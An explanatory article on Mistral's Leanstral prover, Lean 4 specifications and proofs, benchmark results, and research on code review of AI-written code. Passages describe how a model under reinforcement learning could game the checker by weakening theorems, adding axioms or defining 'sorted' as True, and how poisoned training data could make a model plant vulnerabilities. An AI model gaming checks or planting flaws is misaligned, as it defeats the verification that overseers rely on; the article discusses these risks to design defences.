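# Leanstral and formal proof as a replacement for human review of AI-generated code

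## Specifications, proofs and the program that checks them

Formal verification means proving that a computer program meets a precise statement of what it must do, for every input the statement allows, with a machine checking the proof. It can replace or supplement human review, in which a person reads code (or a mathematical proof) and decides whether to accept it. Lean 4, one of several systems for formal verification, is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a single file can contain programs, statements about them and proofs of those statements. In March 2026, the French company Mistral AI released Leanstral, an AI model that writes proofs in Lean 4. Mistral argues that such proofs could replace human review.

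Verifying a program involves an implementation, a specification and a proof. The implementation is the program itself, which may or may not do what people want. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do. The proof is an argument that the implementation meets the specification.

A person or an AI model can write the implementation and the proof that it meets the specification. Nobody has to trust either in advance, because the kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks every step of the proof. A person or a model can also draft the specification, but somebody has to read it, because it can be checked only against what people intended. Princeton's *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter for the proof assistant Rocq, notes that "you can't prove that you have the right specification".

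### Sorting a list

Sorting numbers is a common teaching example because everyone knows what the result should look like. The version below follows *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of an online Lean course, but changes the names. It uses insertion sort, which sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, then puts the first number back where it belongs.

```lean
def place (n : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
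  | []        => [n]
  | m :: rest => if n ≤ m then n :: m :: rest else m :: place n rest

def isort : List Nat → List Nat
  | []        => []
  | n :: rest => place n (isort rest)
```

Here `[]` is the empty list and `n :: rest` is a list that starts with `n` and continues with `rest`. That is the whole implementation. The specification is a separate definition:

```lean
def CorrectSort (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
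  ∀ input, (f input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f input).Perm input
```

The definition requires that, for every list of natural numbers, the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each element is at most as large as every element after it, and `Perm` means that both lists contain the same elements the same number of times. The definition doesn't mention insertion sort, so it applies to any function `f`. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the same two conditions for a much less familiar algorithm.

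The proof of `CorrectSort isort` is by induction. Every list is built from the empty list by adding elements to the front, so it is enough to show that the claim holds for `[]`, and that whenever it holds for a list `rest`, it also holds for `n :: rest`. For `[]`, `isort` returns `[]`, which is in order and is a rearrangement of itself. For `n :: rest`, it returns `place n (isort rest)`. By the induction hypothesis (the assumption that the claim holds for `rest`), `isort rest` is in order and is a rearrangement of `rest`. The proof still needs two facts about `place`.

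One fact to prove is that `place n xs` is always a rearrangement of `n :: xs`, which takes its own induction. If `n` goes at the front, the two lists are identical. Otherwise `xs` is `m :: rest`, and the result is `m :: place n rest`. By the induction hypothesis, `place n rest` is a rearrangement of `n :: rest`, so the result is a rearrangement of `m :: n :: rest`. Swapping the first two elements gives `n :: m :: rest`, which is `n :: xs`.

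The other is that if `xs` is in order, `place n xs` is in order too. When `n ≤ m`, `n` goes in front of `m`, and since `m` is at most as large as everything after it, so is `n`. When `n` is larger than `m`, `m` stays at the front and `n` goes somewhere into the tail. The new tail contains only `n` and the old elements, by the fact about rearrangement, so `m` is no larger than anything in it. The new tail is also in order, by the induction hypothesis, so the whole list is in order. The proof takes about sixty lines of Lean in the course chapter, for a six-line program.

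### What a weaker specification lets through

Suppose the author of the specification remembers that the output must be in order and forgets about the rearrangement.

```lean
def InOrder (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ input, (f input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def throwAway : List Nat → List Nat := fun _ => []

theorem throwAway_ok : InOrder throwAway := fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function `throwAway` ignores its input and returns the empty list. The empty list is in order because it has no two elements to be out of order, so the proof is one line long. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem shows only that the output is in order, not that the function sorts its input. Leaving out the requirement that the output be in order also makes the specification too weak, because a function that returns its input unchanged always returns a rearrangement of it.

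An obvious fix is to require the output to be the same length as the input. That rules out `throwAway` but very little else. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* shows a program that overwrites an array of length n with the numbers 1 to n. The result is sorted and has the right length, but the original data are gone.

Even `CorrectSort` doesn't limit time or memory, so an extremely slow sort would satisfy it. This is usually tolerable for sorting, but it may not be for cryptographic code, because an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a computation takes. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a proof can rule out such a leak, provided the specification requires that running time not depend on the key.

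The definitions a specification relies on can also mislead. In Lean, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, 1/0 equals 0, and for natural numbers 0 − 1 also equals 0, because it is convenient for every operation to return something. If someone specified a banking program using natural numbers and required the balance minus the withdrawal to be at least zero, every program would meet that condition. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course, call the general problem specification risk. They advise reviewing definitions and statements separately from proofs, and having someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone starts work on proving it.

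Partial remedies exist inside the formal language. The Princeton chapter defines "sorted" twice, by comparing neighbours and by comparing positions, and sets the proof that the definitions agree as an exercise. A mistake would then go unnoticed only if it occurred in both. De Moura recommends using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. If `isort` were the specification, the theorem about a faster function `quick` would be that `quick input = isort input` for every input. A reader then has to understand only the slow program.

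### Proofs and tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A faulty version of `isort` that returns any list of more than a thousand numbers unchanged would pass every test on short lists, and a suite may well contain only short lists. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail, would probably catch this fault, but it too covers only the inputs it generates. `CorrectSort` cannot be proved for the faulty version, because it must hold for every input and fails on long unsorted lists.

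De Moura says that testing gives confidence while proof gives a guarantee, and he regards them as complementary. They complement each other because a proof covers all inputs but only the properties in the specification, while a test covers a single input but can check everything about the output if it compares the complete output with the right answer. For example, `throwAway` has a valid proof but fails a single test that checks whether `[3, 1, 2]` comes back as `[1, 2, 3]`.

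A proof about "every input" covers only the inputs that the specification allows. Lean's home page shows a binary search, a fast way to look up a value in an array, with a theorem that if the search finds nothing, the value is absent. The theorem applies only to sorted arrays, so whoever calls the function has to make sure that this precondition holds.

### From proof script to proof term

People and models seldom write Lean proofs in the form that the kernel checks. They usually write a script of tactics, which are commands for building a proof step by step. This small example, a variant of one in Freer and Subramanian's notes, proves that if "p and q" holds then so does "q and p":

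```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two halves, and each `exact` line supplies a proof of one half. Running the script produces a proof term, a complete formal object with no commands. Here the term is `fun p q h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, a function that takes a proof of "p and q" and returns its two parts in the opposite order.

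In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, just as "integer" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Lean's kernel can therefore check a proof by checking its type. For `swap`, the kernel checks that the first part of the pair proves `q` and the second proves `p`. If the parts were reversed, the term would have the wrong type and the kernel would reject it.

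The kernel receives only the proof term, so it makes no difference how the term was found. In the same way, anyone can confirm that 8,633 is 89 times 97 by multiplying, without knowing how the factors were found. Freer and Subramanian compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which an untrusted party produces and a small trusted program checks. A tactic may run a long and badly written search, and an AI model may guess at hundreds of scripts that fail. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, the worst that a bug in a tactic can cause is a confusing error message, never an incorrect proof. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, which Freer and Subramanian put at about 8,000 lines of C++, but not the far larger body of code that searches for proofs.

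This protection covers the proof but not the statement. A valid term proves exactly the theorem that Lean has recorded, and a dishonest author could change a definition deep in a file that no reader will open, or use a character that looks like another. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own proof checkers, notes that a minimal checker cannot protect against this, because everything in such a file is logically sound. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the same precautions for unreviewed AI-generated proofs as for deliberately deceptive ones. In its strictest procedure, a person first writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file, and a tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

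### "Sorry" and the list of axioms

An author working on a long proof can write `sorry` in place of any missing part. Lean then treats the gap as filled and issues a warning. This is useful for planning, but a finished proof that contains `sorry` can't be trusted, because Lean accepts `sorry` as a proof of any statement, including a false one.

The word relies on an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Authors can also declare their own axioms, and Lean cannot check that they are true. Lean's *Axioms* demonstrates this in two lines, declaring a false statement as an axiom and using it to prove the theorem 2 = 5.

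Lean does keep track of them, though. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. The inherited ones matter because Lean's editor shows its marks of approval beside a theorem even when a lemma underneath it contains a `sorry`. An ordinary finished proof lists at most three:

- `propext`, by which two statements that imply each other count as equal;
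- `Quot.sound`, which lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when they build the integers out of pairs of natural numbers;
- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty without specifying which.

If `sorryAx` appears, something is unfinished. Any other name needs an explanation. Some proofs run a large calculation in compiled code, which can be 10,000 times faster than running it inside the kernel, according to Freer and Subramanian. The result then depends on the compiler being correct, so since version 4.29 Lean has recorded each such calculation as a separate axiom.

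A clean list has no bearing on whether the theorem is worth having. The one for `throwAway_ok` is empty.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. For a program that somebody intends to run, it helps to lay this out as a chain from the intention to the machine:

intention → specification → source code → compiler → runtime → machine

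| Link | What can go wrong | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | The specification omits or misstates something people wanted | No |
| Specification to source code | The program breaks the specification on some input | **Yes** |
| Source code to compiled program | The compiler changes what the program does | No |
| Compiled program to runtime | The supporting code, such as memory management, misbehaves | No |
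| Runtime to machine | The operating system or the hardware fails | No |

The covered link depends on Lean's logic being consistent, any extra axioms being true, and the kernel being free of soundness bugs, which are faults that let a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. Independent checkers, separately written programs that recheck Lean proofs, reduce dependence on any one kernel.

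In Lean, the program people prove things about and the program they run come from the same source code, so the steps after it are easy to overlook. *Elaboration and Compilation*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes how the two programs diverge early. The kernel receives each function with its recursion rewritten into a basic form that is certain to terminate. The compiler receives the function with its recursion intact and translates it into C, which a C compiler then compiles. An author can also tell Lean to substitute faster code for a function when the program runs. A proof about the original function doesn't establish that the substitute matches it. Mario Carneiro, who has written on Lean's type theory, lists the assumption that every such substitute matches its original among the things to trust, in a list reproduced in *Type Checking in Lean 4*.

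Which parts of the chain matter depends on the use. A mathematical theorem isn't run, so you need to trust only the statement, the checker and the computer that runs the checker, not the compiler, the runtime or the compiled program. For software in another language, you must also trust the tool that translates it into Lean, such as Aeneas for Rust programs, because the proof is about the translation.

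## Mistral's argument and the Leanstral models

Mistral released Leanstral on 16 March 2026 with a post titled "Leanstral: Open-Source foundation for trustworthy vibe-coding". Vibe-coding means letting an AI model write software and accepting the result without reading it closely. Mistral AI hopes to make this acceptable even in research mathematics and critical software. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

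1. AI agents, which edit files and run programs on their own, produce code and mathematics faster than qualified people can check them. Human review is therefore what limits their use in demanding work.
2. An agent can write a formal proof that its code meets a strict specification, along with the code itself.
3. Lean is a "perfect verifier". It accepts only valid proofs, so nobody has to read them, and a model can try as often as it likes.
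4. Stating what a program should do takes people much less effort than reviewing the program.
5. Therefore people need only state what they want, and can leave the code and the proofs to machines.

Mistral's conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that writing and checking a specification takes less time than reviewing the code. Otherwise, proofs would only move the bottleneck. Mistral presents its proposal as a vision, with Leanstral as the first major step. The models mainly provide evidence that agents can write the proofs. Whether review is the bottleneck is a question for studies of code review. In 2026, Lean's own checker also turned out to have faults.

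### How much people would still have to read

Leonardo de Moura had published a similar argument two weeks earlier, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* His main example of failed review is Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users and survived two years of code review. He argues that AI now produces code far faster, and that people stop reading it carefully because it is good enough most of the time. He also worries that someone could tamper with a model's training data to make it plant subtle vulnerabilities, possibly designed to get past a known test suite. A specification that doesn't come from the model would be a standard outside the attacker's control, at least for the properties it mentions.

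De Moura expects people to do more than Mistral's phrase "humans dictate what they want" suggests. He thinks engineers will spend more of their time writing specifications and designing systems, and that somebody will have to decide what "correct" means for a voting system or a medical device. He also wants the checker to be independent of the AI's supplier, because a company that provided both would have a conflict of interest. Leanstral meets that condition because Mistral doesn't control Lean.

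Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, contrasts auditing 5,000 lines of AI-written Rust or C++ with reading a 25-line specification, and estimates that review would fall by 90%. The 25 lines are an illustration, and he has not yet measured the reduction. Under his proposal, engineers would review no code, only specifications and automatic measurements such as speed and memory use. He did measure cost on five Rust components, and found that having an agent specify and verify its own code raised it for all five, by a factor of less than 1.4 for three and at most 2.9 for the other two.

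Hickey tests specifications rather than assuming that short ones are good. One of his automatic checks inserts bugs into the program and confirms that the proof then fails. This could expose the flaw in `InOrder`, the sorting specification that doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, because a sort that loses elements still satisfies it. The check can still miss a weak specification, since a proof may fail simply because the altered code needs a different proof.

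The length of specifications was a main point of dispute on the forum Hacker News, where Poudlardo's post *Leanstral* drew 177 comments within two days. The user TimTheTinker asked how anyone could know a Lean specification was right without human review, which seemed to put everyone "back to square 1". naasking replied that specifications are smaller than programs, just as a program in a modern language is smaller than the equivalent machine instructions, so people still have less to read.

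AlotOfReading answered a similar claim with figures for seL4, an operating system kernel and a standard example of formal verification. Its 8,700 lines of C corresponded to about 15,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, and these needed over 100,000 lines of proof. The user auggierose objected that the proof's length doesn't matter because a machine checks it, and that a specification full of low-level detail is a sign of poor abstraction. AlotOfReading agreed that the proof and the specification differ, but said that judging whether the theorems are the right ones can be as hard as understanding the program. AlotOfReading added that most people in the field have at some time proved something slightly different from what they intended.

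How short a specification can be depends on the program. For a compression library, one line can require that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, however complicated the code is. An operating system does hundreds of different things, which no single line can cover. Hickey's ratio of 200 to 1 is plausible for software like the compression library but far from what the builders of the seL4 kernel got.

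The reader's skill matters too. A commenter on the forum Lobsters, discussing *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, described specifications that novices had generated with AI in TLA+, another formal language. A typical file defined "valid" as "P or Q" and then proved that if neither P nor Q holds, the thing isn't valid, which only restates the definition. The only people the commenter had seen avoid this mistake could already write TLA+.

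Another commenter there disputed de Moura's claim that verified components are safe to combine. Components can each meet their own specification but together break a rule for the whole system. For example, if two phones are set to forward calls to each other, both behave as specified, but no call gets through. A third participant suggested that de Moura meant a single specification shared by all the components. That would answer the objection, but someone would have to write and read the shared specification.

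### The model and its tools

Leanstral has 119 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses about 6.5 billion of them at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only some of its small networks, or "experts", in this case four of 128. Running it therefore takes about as much computation as running a much smaller model, but the computer still needs memory for all 119 billion parameters. When one Hacker News user described it as a model for an ordinary laptop, another pointed out that only the most powerful MacBooks could hold it. Mistral published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. The July 2026 version, Leanstral 1.5, is the same size. Mistral retired the original at the end of June, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026).

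Leanstral works inside a project much as a programmer does, editing files, running commands and querying the Lean language server, a program that reports errors, types and what remains to be proved at a given point in a file. In the proof of `swap`, for instance, the server would report two remaining goals, `q` and `p`, after the `constructor` line. The model can then try a tactic, look at the new goals or the error message, and try something else.

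In one of Mistral's examples from March, a user of the Proof Assistants Stack Exchange had a script that stopped compiling in a new version of Lean, one too recent for Leanstral to have seen in training. Leanstral built a small test file that reproduced the failure. It found that the script used the keyword `def` to give a type a second name, and that the rewriting tactic didn't expand that name into its definition. Replacing `def` with `abbrev`, which lets the tactic expand the name, solved the problem.

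The model is much less reliable without Lean to correct it. Mistral AI's model card, *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, includes a sample answer that defines a counter whose only rule takes it from n to n + 1. The answer then states that the rule takes 0 to every positive number, and calls the proof trivial. The statement is false because one step from 0 leads only to 1. Lean would accept no proof of it, and an agent with access to Lean would soon discover the error.

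Lean gives less help with translation. Mistral also asked Leanstral to convert the definition of a small programming language from Rocq into Lean, and then to prove that if a variable X starts at n and a certain program in that language finishes, X ends at n + 2. The proof is valid, but it can't show that the Lean definitions match the Rocq ones, so somebody has to compare them. The theorem also leaves open whether the program changes any other variable.

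### Training against a checker

Mistral AI gave Leanstral 1.5 further general training, then trained it on worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Formal proof suits this method because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes two training environments.

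In one, the model receives a theorem statement and must prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, reads the compiler's response and revises until a proof compiles or its budget runs out. In the other, it uses ordinary files, commands and the language server for longer jobs, such as completing a half-finished set of proofs. These jobs can exceed the 256,000 tokens the model can take in at once. When they do, the system condenses the history so far and the model continues from the shorter version, a step called compaction.

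A model that can edit files could earn a reward without proving anything by weakening the theorem, adding a convenient axiom, or running code that modifies Lean's own state to register a theorem that the kernel never checked. Mistral therefore ends each job in the file-editing environment by running its own version of a program called SafeVerify, which receives a list of the theorems the model was supposed to prove.

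According to its notes, *SafeVerify* compares two compiled Lean files. The target file contains the required statements, with `sorry` in place of whatever is missing, and the submission is the model's attempt to fill the gaps. SafeVerify first runs the contents of both files through the kernel again, which catches anything that bypassed the kernel earlier. It then confirms that every theorem in the target appears in the submission with the same name and statement, that definitions which were already complete haven't changed, and that nothing depends on an axiom outside the standard three. It also rejects functions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, because these could contain infinite loops.

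SafeVerify leaves some checks to other tools. By default, it doesn't recheck the files that a submission imports. It also doesn't look for the keywords `implemented_by` and `extern`, which let an author make Lean run substitute code that the proof doesn't cover.

### FLTEval and the price of a proof

Most tests of AI provers consist of separate competition problems. Mistral wanted a test closer to daily work, so it built FLTEval from pull requests (proposed sets of changes) to a public project that is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. For each pull request, the model has to complete all the proofs and correctly define any new mathematical concepts. The March results compare Leanstral with three of Anthropic's Claude models. Pass@k means a model gets k attempts at each task and needs only one success.

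| Model | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.6 | $1,650 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7 | $549 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.0 | $184 |
| Leanstral, one attempt | 21.9 | $18 |
| Leanstral, pass@2 | 26.3 | $36 |
| Leanstral, pass@4 | 29.3 | $72 |
| Leanstral, pass@8 | 31.0 | $145 |
| Leanstral, pass@16 | 31.9 | $290 |

Leanstral also beat much larger open-weight models. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, needed four attempts to reach 25.4, while GLM5 and Kimi-K2.5 levelled off at about 16.6 and 20.1.

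In July, Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9 on a single attempt and 43.2 at pass@8. Mistral's July post gives the earlier model's pass@8 score as 31.9, but the March table lists 31.0 at pass@8 and 31.9 at pass@16. The improvement at pass@8 is therefore 12.2 points if the March table is right, or 11.3 if the July post is.

Several Hacker News users were unimpressed in March. jasonjmcghee wrote that a model trained specially for this task did significantly worse than Opus. Opus cost about six times as much as Leanstral's best result, but to jasonjmcghee it seemed "totally worth it". andai asked why anyone who cared about correctness would choose a weaker model to save money. Others replied that an organisation can run Leanstral on its own machines and keep its data private, and that making many cheap attempts is useful when a checker can pick out the good ones.

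In March, however, Leanstral did not match Opus's score, even with repeated cheap attempts. Mistral wrote that Leanstral "continues to scale linearly", but the user igravious disputed this, and the table supports igravious. Successive doublings of the number of attempts added 4.4, 3.0, 1.7 and 0.9 points. If the gains had kept halving, the first Leanstral would not have scored much above 33 with any number of attempts.

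Leanstral 1.5 overtook Opus 4.6 when given eight attempts, at a seventh of the cost by Mistral's calculation. With one attempt, it was still more than ten points behind. The comparison is fair for a buyer who wants the most proofs for their money. It is less informative about which model is the better prover, because Opus might also improve with seven more attempts.

### When several attempts are fair

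In most uses of AI, pass@k overstates how useful a model is. If one of eight answers to a medical question is correct, somebody still has to work out which one. In Lean, the kernel does this with almost no compute, so the user gets a valid proof without having to look at the failed attempts. A Hacker News user, ainch, called Lean one of the few cases where the measure makes sense.

If a model has a 20% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then eight attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The model therefore succeeds at least once about 83% of the time. In general, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt.

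FLTEval scores rise much more slowly with extra attempts than they would under this formula if all tasks were equally hard. With a 21.9% chance on every task, Leanstral would have scored about 98 after sixteen attempts, but it scored 31.9. Evidently the tasks divide quite sharply into those it can usually do within a few tries and those it can hardly ever do. Extra attempts help with the tasks in between.

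Pass@k is harder to defend where the task asks for a new definition. Suppose that the target file leaves the meaning of "sorted" to the model:

```lean
def IsSorted (l : List Nat) : Prop := sorry

theorem isort_sorted (l : List Nat) : IsSorted (isort l) := sorry
```

A model could fill the gaps like this:

```lean
def IsSorted (l : List Nat) : Prop := True

theorem isort_sorted (l : List Nat) : IsSorted (isort l) := True.intro
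```

Now every list counts as sorted, so the theorem is trivially true. The names and statements match the target, and the proof uses no unusual axioms. SafeVerify would accept the submission because it allows any content for a definition that the target leaves open. It also allows changes to a complete definition that relies on an open one.

Additional attempts make this worse because each is another chance to find a definition that makes the theorem easy, and the kernel doesn't check whether a definition is useful. More theorems would help. The definition above would fail if the target also required a proof that `[2, 1]` is not sorted. Real pull requests often contain several theorems that constrain a new definition in this way, but someone who knows the mathematics has to judge whether they constrain it enough. The same is true of software, where the specification is itself made up of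 definitions.

### Long proofs

PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, with their statements already written in Lean. Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of them at pass@8, for about $4 per problem. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 in its most intensive setting, which Mistral estimates cost $300 or more per problem.

The result depended heavily on how many tokens the model could use per attempt. Leanstral 1.5 solved 44 problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens, 244 with 200,000, 493 with a million and 587 with four million. Mistral takes this as a sign that the model uses the extra tokens productively instead of giving up or repeating itself. The increase from one million to four million tokens still added 94 problems, though far fewer than the earlier increases did.

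Mistral's best example of a long proof concerns a data structure called an AVL tree. An AVL tree stores ordered data in branches and rearranges itself after each change so that the heights of the two branches at every node differ by at most one. Leanstral 1.5 proved that insertion and deletion in an implementation of AVL trees take time at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of items. `CorrectSort` placed no limit on running time, and this proof shows how a specification can include one. The code uses a construction called `TimeM`, which keeps a count of steps alongside the result of each function, and the theorem bounds that count.

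In its proof, Leanstral first showed that insertion takes at most 48 steps for each level of the tree, plus a constant. It then related the height of the tree to the number of items. The usual argument for this starts with N(h), the fewest items a tree of height h can hold. One branch must have height h − 1, and the other at least h − 2, so N(h) = N(h − 1) + N(h − 2) + 1. These numbers grow exponentially, like the Fibonacci numbers, so the height can grow only logarithmically with the number of items, and doubling the items adds only a level or two.

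Leanstral used 2.7 million tokens for this and went through 22 compactions. The work was mostly going through every way the tree might need rebalancing, which few people would do willingly or check with full attention. A reader who wants to rely on the result still has to know what `TimeM` counts as a step. The theorem doesn't bound the running time in seconds on any particular machine.

### From mathematics to software

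FLTEval is closer to software than PutnamBench is. Its tasks come from a large shared project with its own definitions and lemmas, which refer to each other across many files, and a model has to navigate them. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify this as the main structural difference between competition mathematics and real verification. Competition problems draw on Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics, whereas a verified compiler or protocol defines its own concepts that no shared library contains.

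Xin and colleagues tested provers on 500 theorems from 23 public software-verification projects. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model specialised in Lean mathematics, proved 5.2% when it had the whole project to draw on. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro proved 34.8%, with help from rounds of error messages. When the models were given only the relevant definitions and lemmas, the scores rose to 5.6% and 41.0%, so finding the right material is only part of the difficulty. A specialist prover can still do well on software. On a subset of 100 tasks, Harmonic's Aristotle scored 69% and Gemini 65%. Skill at competition mathematics evidently carries over poorly to software in some provers, so a test like FLTEval, which at least requires work in a real project, is better evidence than PutnamBench.

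FLTEval still contains no software. Its tasks involve no numbers that overflow, no loops that might run forever and no memory that changes while a program runs. Mistral AI acknowledges that it trained Leanstral 1.5 primarily for mathematics. The company's direct evidence on software is the AVL proof and a search for bugs in 57 code repositories, in which Leanstral worked on Rust programs translated into Lean. On Hacker News, wazHFsRy asked whether production code would have to be in Lean or people would translate it, and markusde said people do both.

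Another weakness of FLTEval as a measure of ability is that its tasks come from a public project, so the models it tests may have been trained on finished solutions. Such leaks can invalidate a benchmark score even when every proof is valid, according to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). The risk has grown since Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* published a complete Lean proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. *FVSpec*, a set of Lean challenges that AI agents generated from tests of real programs, could be a counterpart to FLTEval for software.

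When Mistral AI released Leanstral 1.5, it acknowledged that Aleph, a closed and more expensive system, ranked higher on PutnamBench. By 25 August 2026 Aleph had solved all 672 problems, at an average of $74 and six hours each, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that EasyProver solved 669 by running many copies of Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5 on different parts of a proof, with no extra training. This fits de Moura's view, which he based on a compression library that Claude had verified, that general-purpose models no longer need special training to write proofs. Leanstral 1.5 still offers a price of about $4 per problem and weights that anyone can keep. The weights matter because providers retire hosted models. The Rundown AI's *Leanstral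 1.5 at a glance* gives 30 September 2026 as the retirement date for Mistral's hosted version, and Opper's *Labs Leanstral 1.5.1* lists a minor update as its successor.

EasyProver's results also show the gap between proving mathematics and verifying ordinary code. It proved either the statement or its negation for all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of small verification problems, so Ganguly and colleagues made a harder test. They had an AI agent write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated these into Lean with Aeneas, and had another agent write statements about the translated programs. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each.

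The translated programs are harder partly because they include details that a mathematical version leaves out. Any addition might overflow and any array lookup might fall outside the array, so the proof has to rule this out each time. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a model wrote them, and a longer time limit might have settled others. EasyProver proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases, such as empty inputs, but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and what it guarantees. Of the statement types, contracts are the closest to the strict specifications that Mistral's argument relies on.

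## Code review when AI writes the code

Mistral's first premise is that human review limits the use of AI in demanding work. In most software projects, colleagues read and comment on pull requests before deciding whether to merge them into the shared code. Since 2025, several groups have measured how this review changes when AI multiplies the number of pull requests.

### Where the 91% figure comes from

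An often-repeated claim is that AI makes code review take 91% longer. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, writes that review times rise by "up to 91%" and cites a literature review, Farrag's *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). Farrag gives the figure without "up to" and takes it from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Faros released the figure in July 2025, according to its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*.

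Faros's *AI Productivity Paradox Report 2025* draws on records of over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-AI quarters, teams merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request was 154% larger, and review time was 91% longer. Since AI use was rising, the high-AI quarters were probably also the most recent ones, so these figures include the effect of anything else that changed at those companies. Faros doesn't define review time. If it is measured from when the author opens the pull request, much of the increase could be time spent waiting.

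The next edition covers 22,000 developers, and its figures are more dramatic. Faros's *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* reports that median time in review rose 441.5% and that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without human or automated review. But merged pull requests per developer rose only 16.2%. Such large differences between editions suggest that the size of the changes depends heavily on the sample and the definitions. The direction of the changes is more believable, because it also appears in data from a source with no product to sell.

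### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

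It reached the target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
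| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Calling review a "bottleneck" is therefore only half right, because reviewers couldn't keep up but most of the code passed review anyway, with less reading. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored still took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

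He and colleagues found little evidence of damage to code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They treat this as evidence only against a sudden drop in quality, since neither measure would detect an unnoticed security hole or code that is getting harder to maintain. Faros, by contrast, reports that production incidents per merged pull request more than tripled. Neither source isolates the effect of reduced review. He and colleagues' estimates of output compare each developer before and after adopting AI, but their figures on review are mostly trends at a single company with unlimited AI budgets.

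### What programmers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. The survey can show how common these experiences are, at least among the 9% of invited developers who answered, but not how many faults got through review.

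The claim that reviewing takes three to four times as long as generating comes from one software architect, among five practitioners interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026). His estimate was for checking by hand what an AI had written in one go. The whole job may still be much quicker than it was without AI, for example if an agent writes a feature in ten minutes and a person takes forty to review it. The same architect said that two thirds of the time now goes into refining specifications. These are ordinary written specifications with no formal logic, so some of the work his team once did in review has already moved to specification, where Mistral wants to put it.

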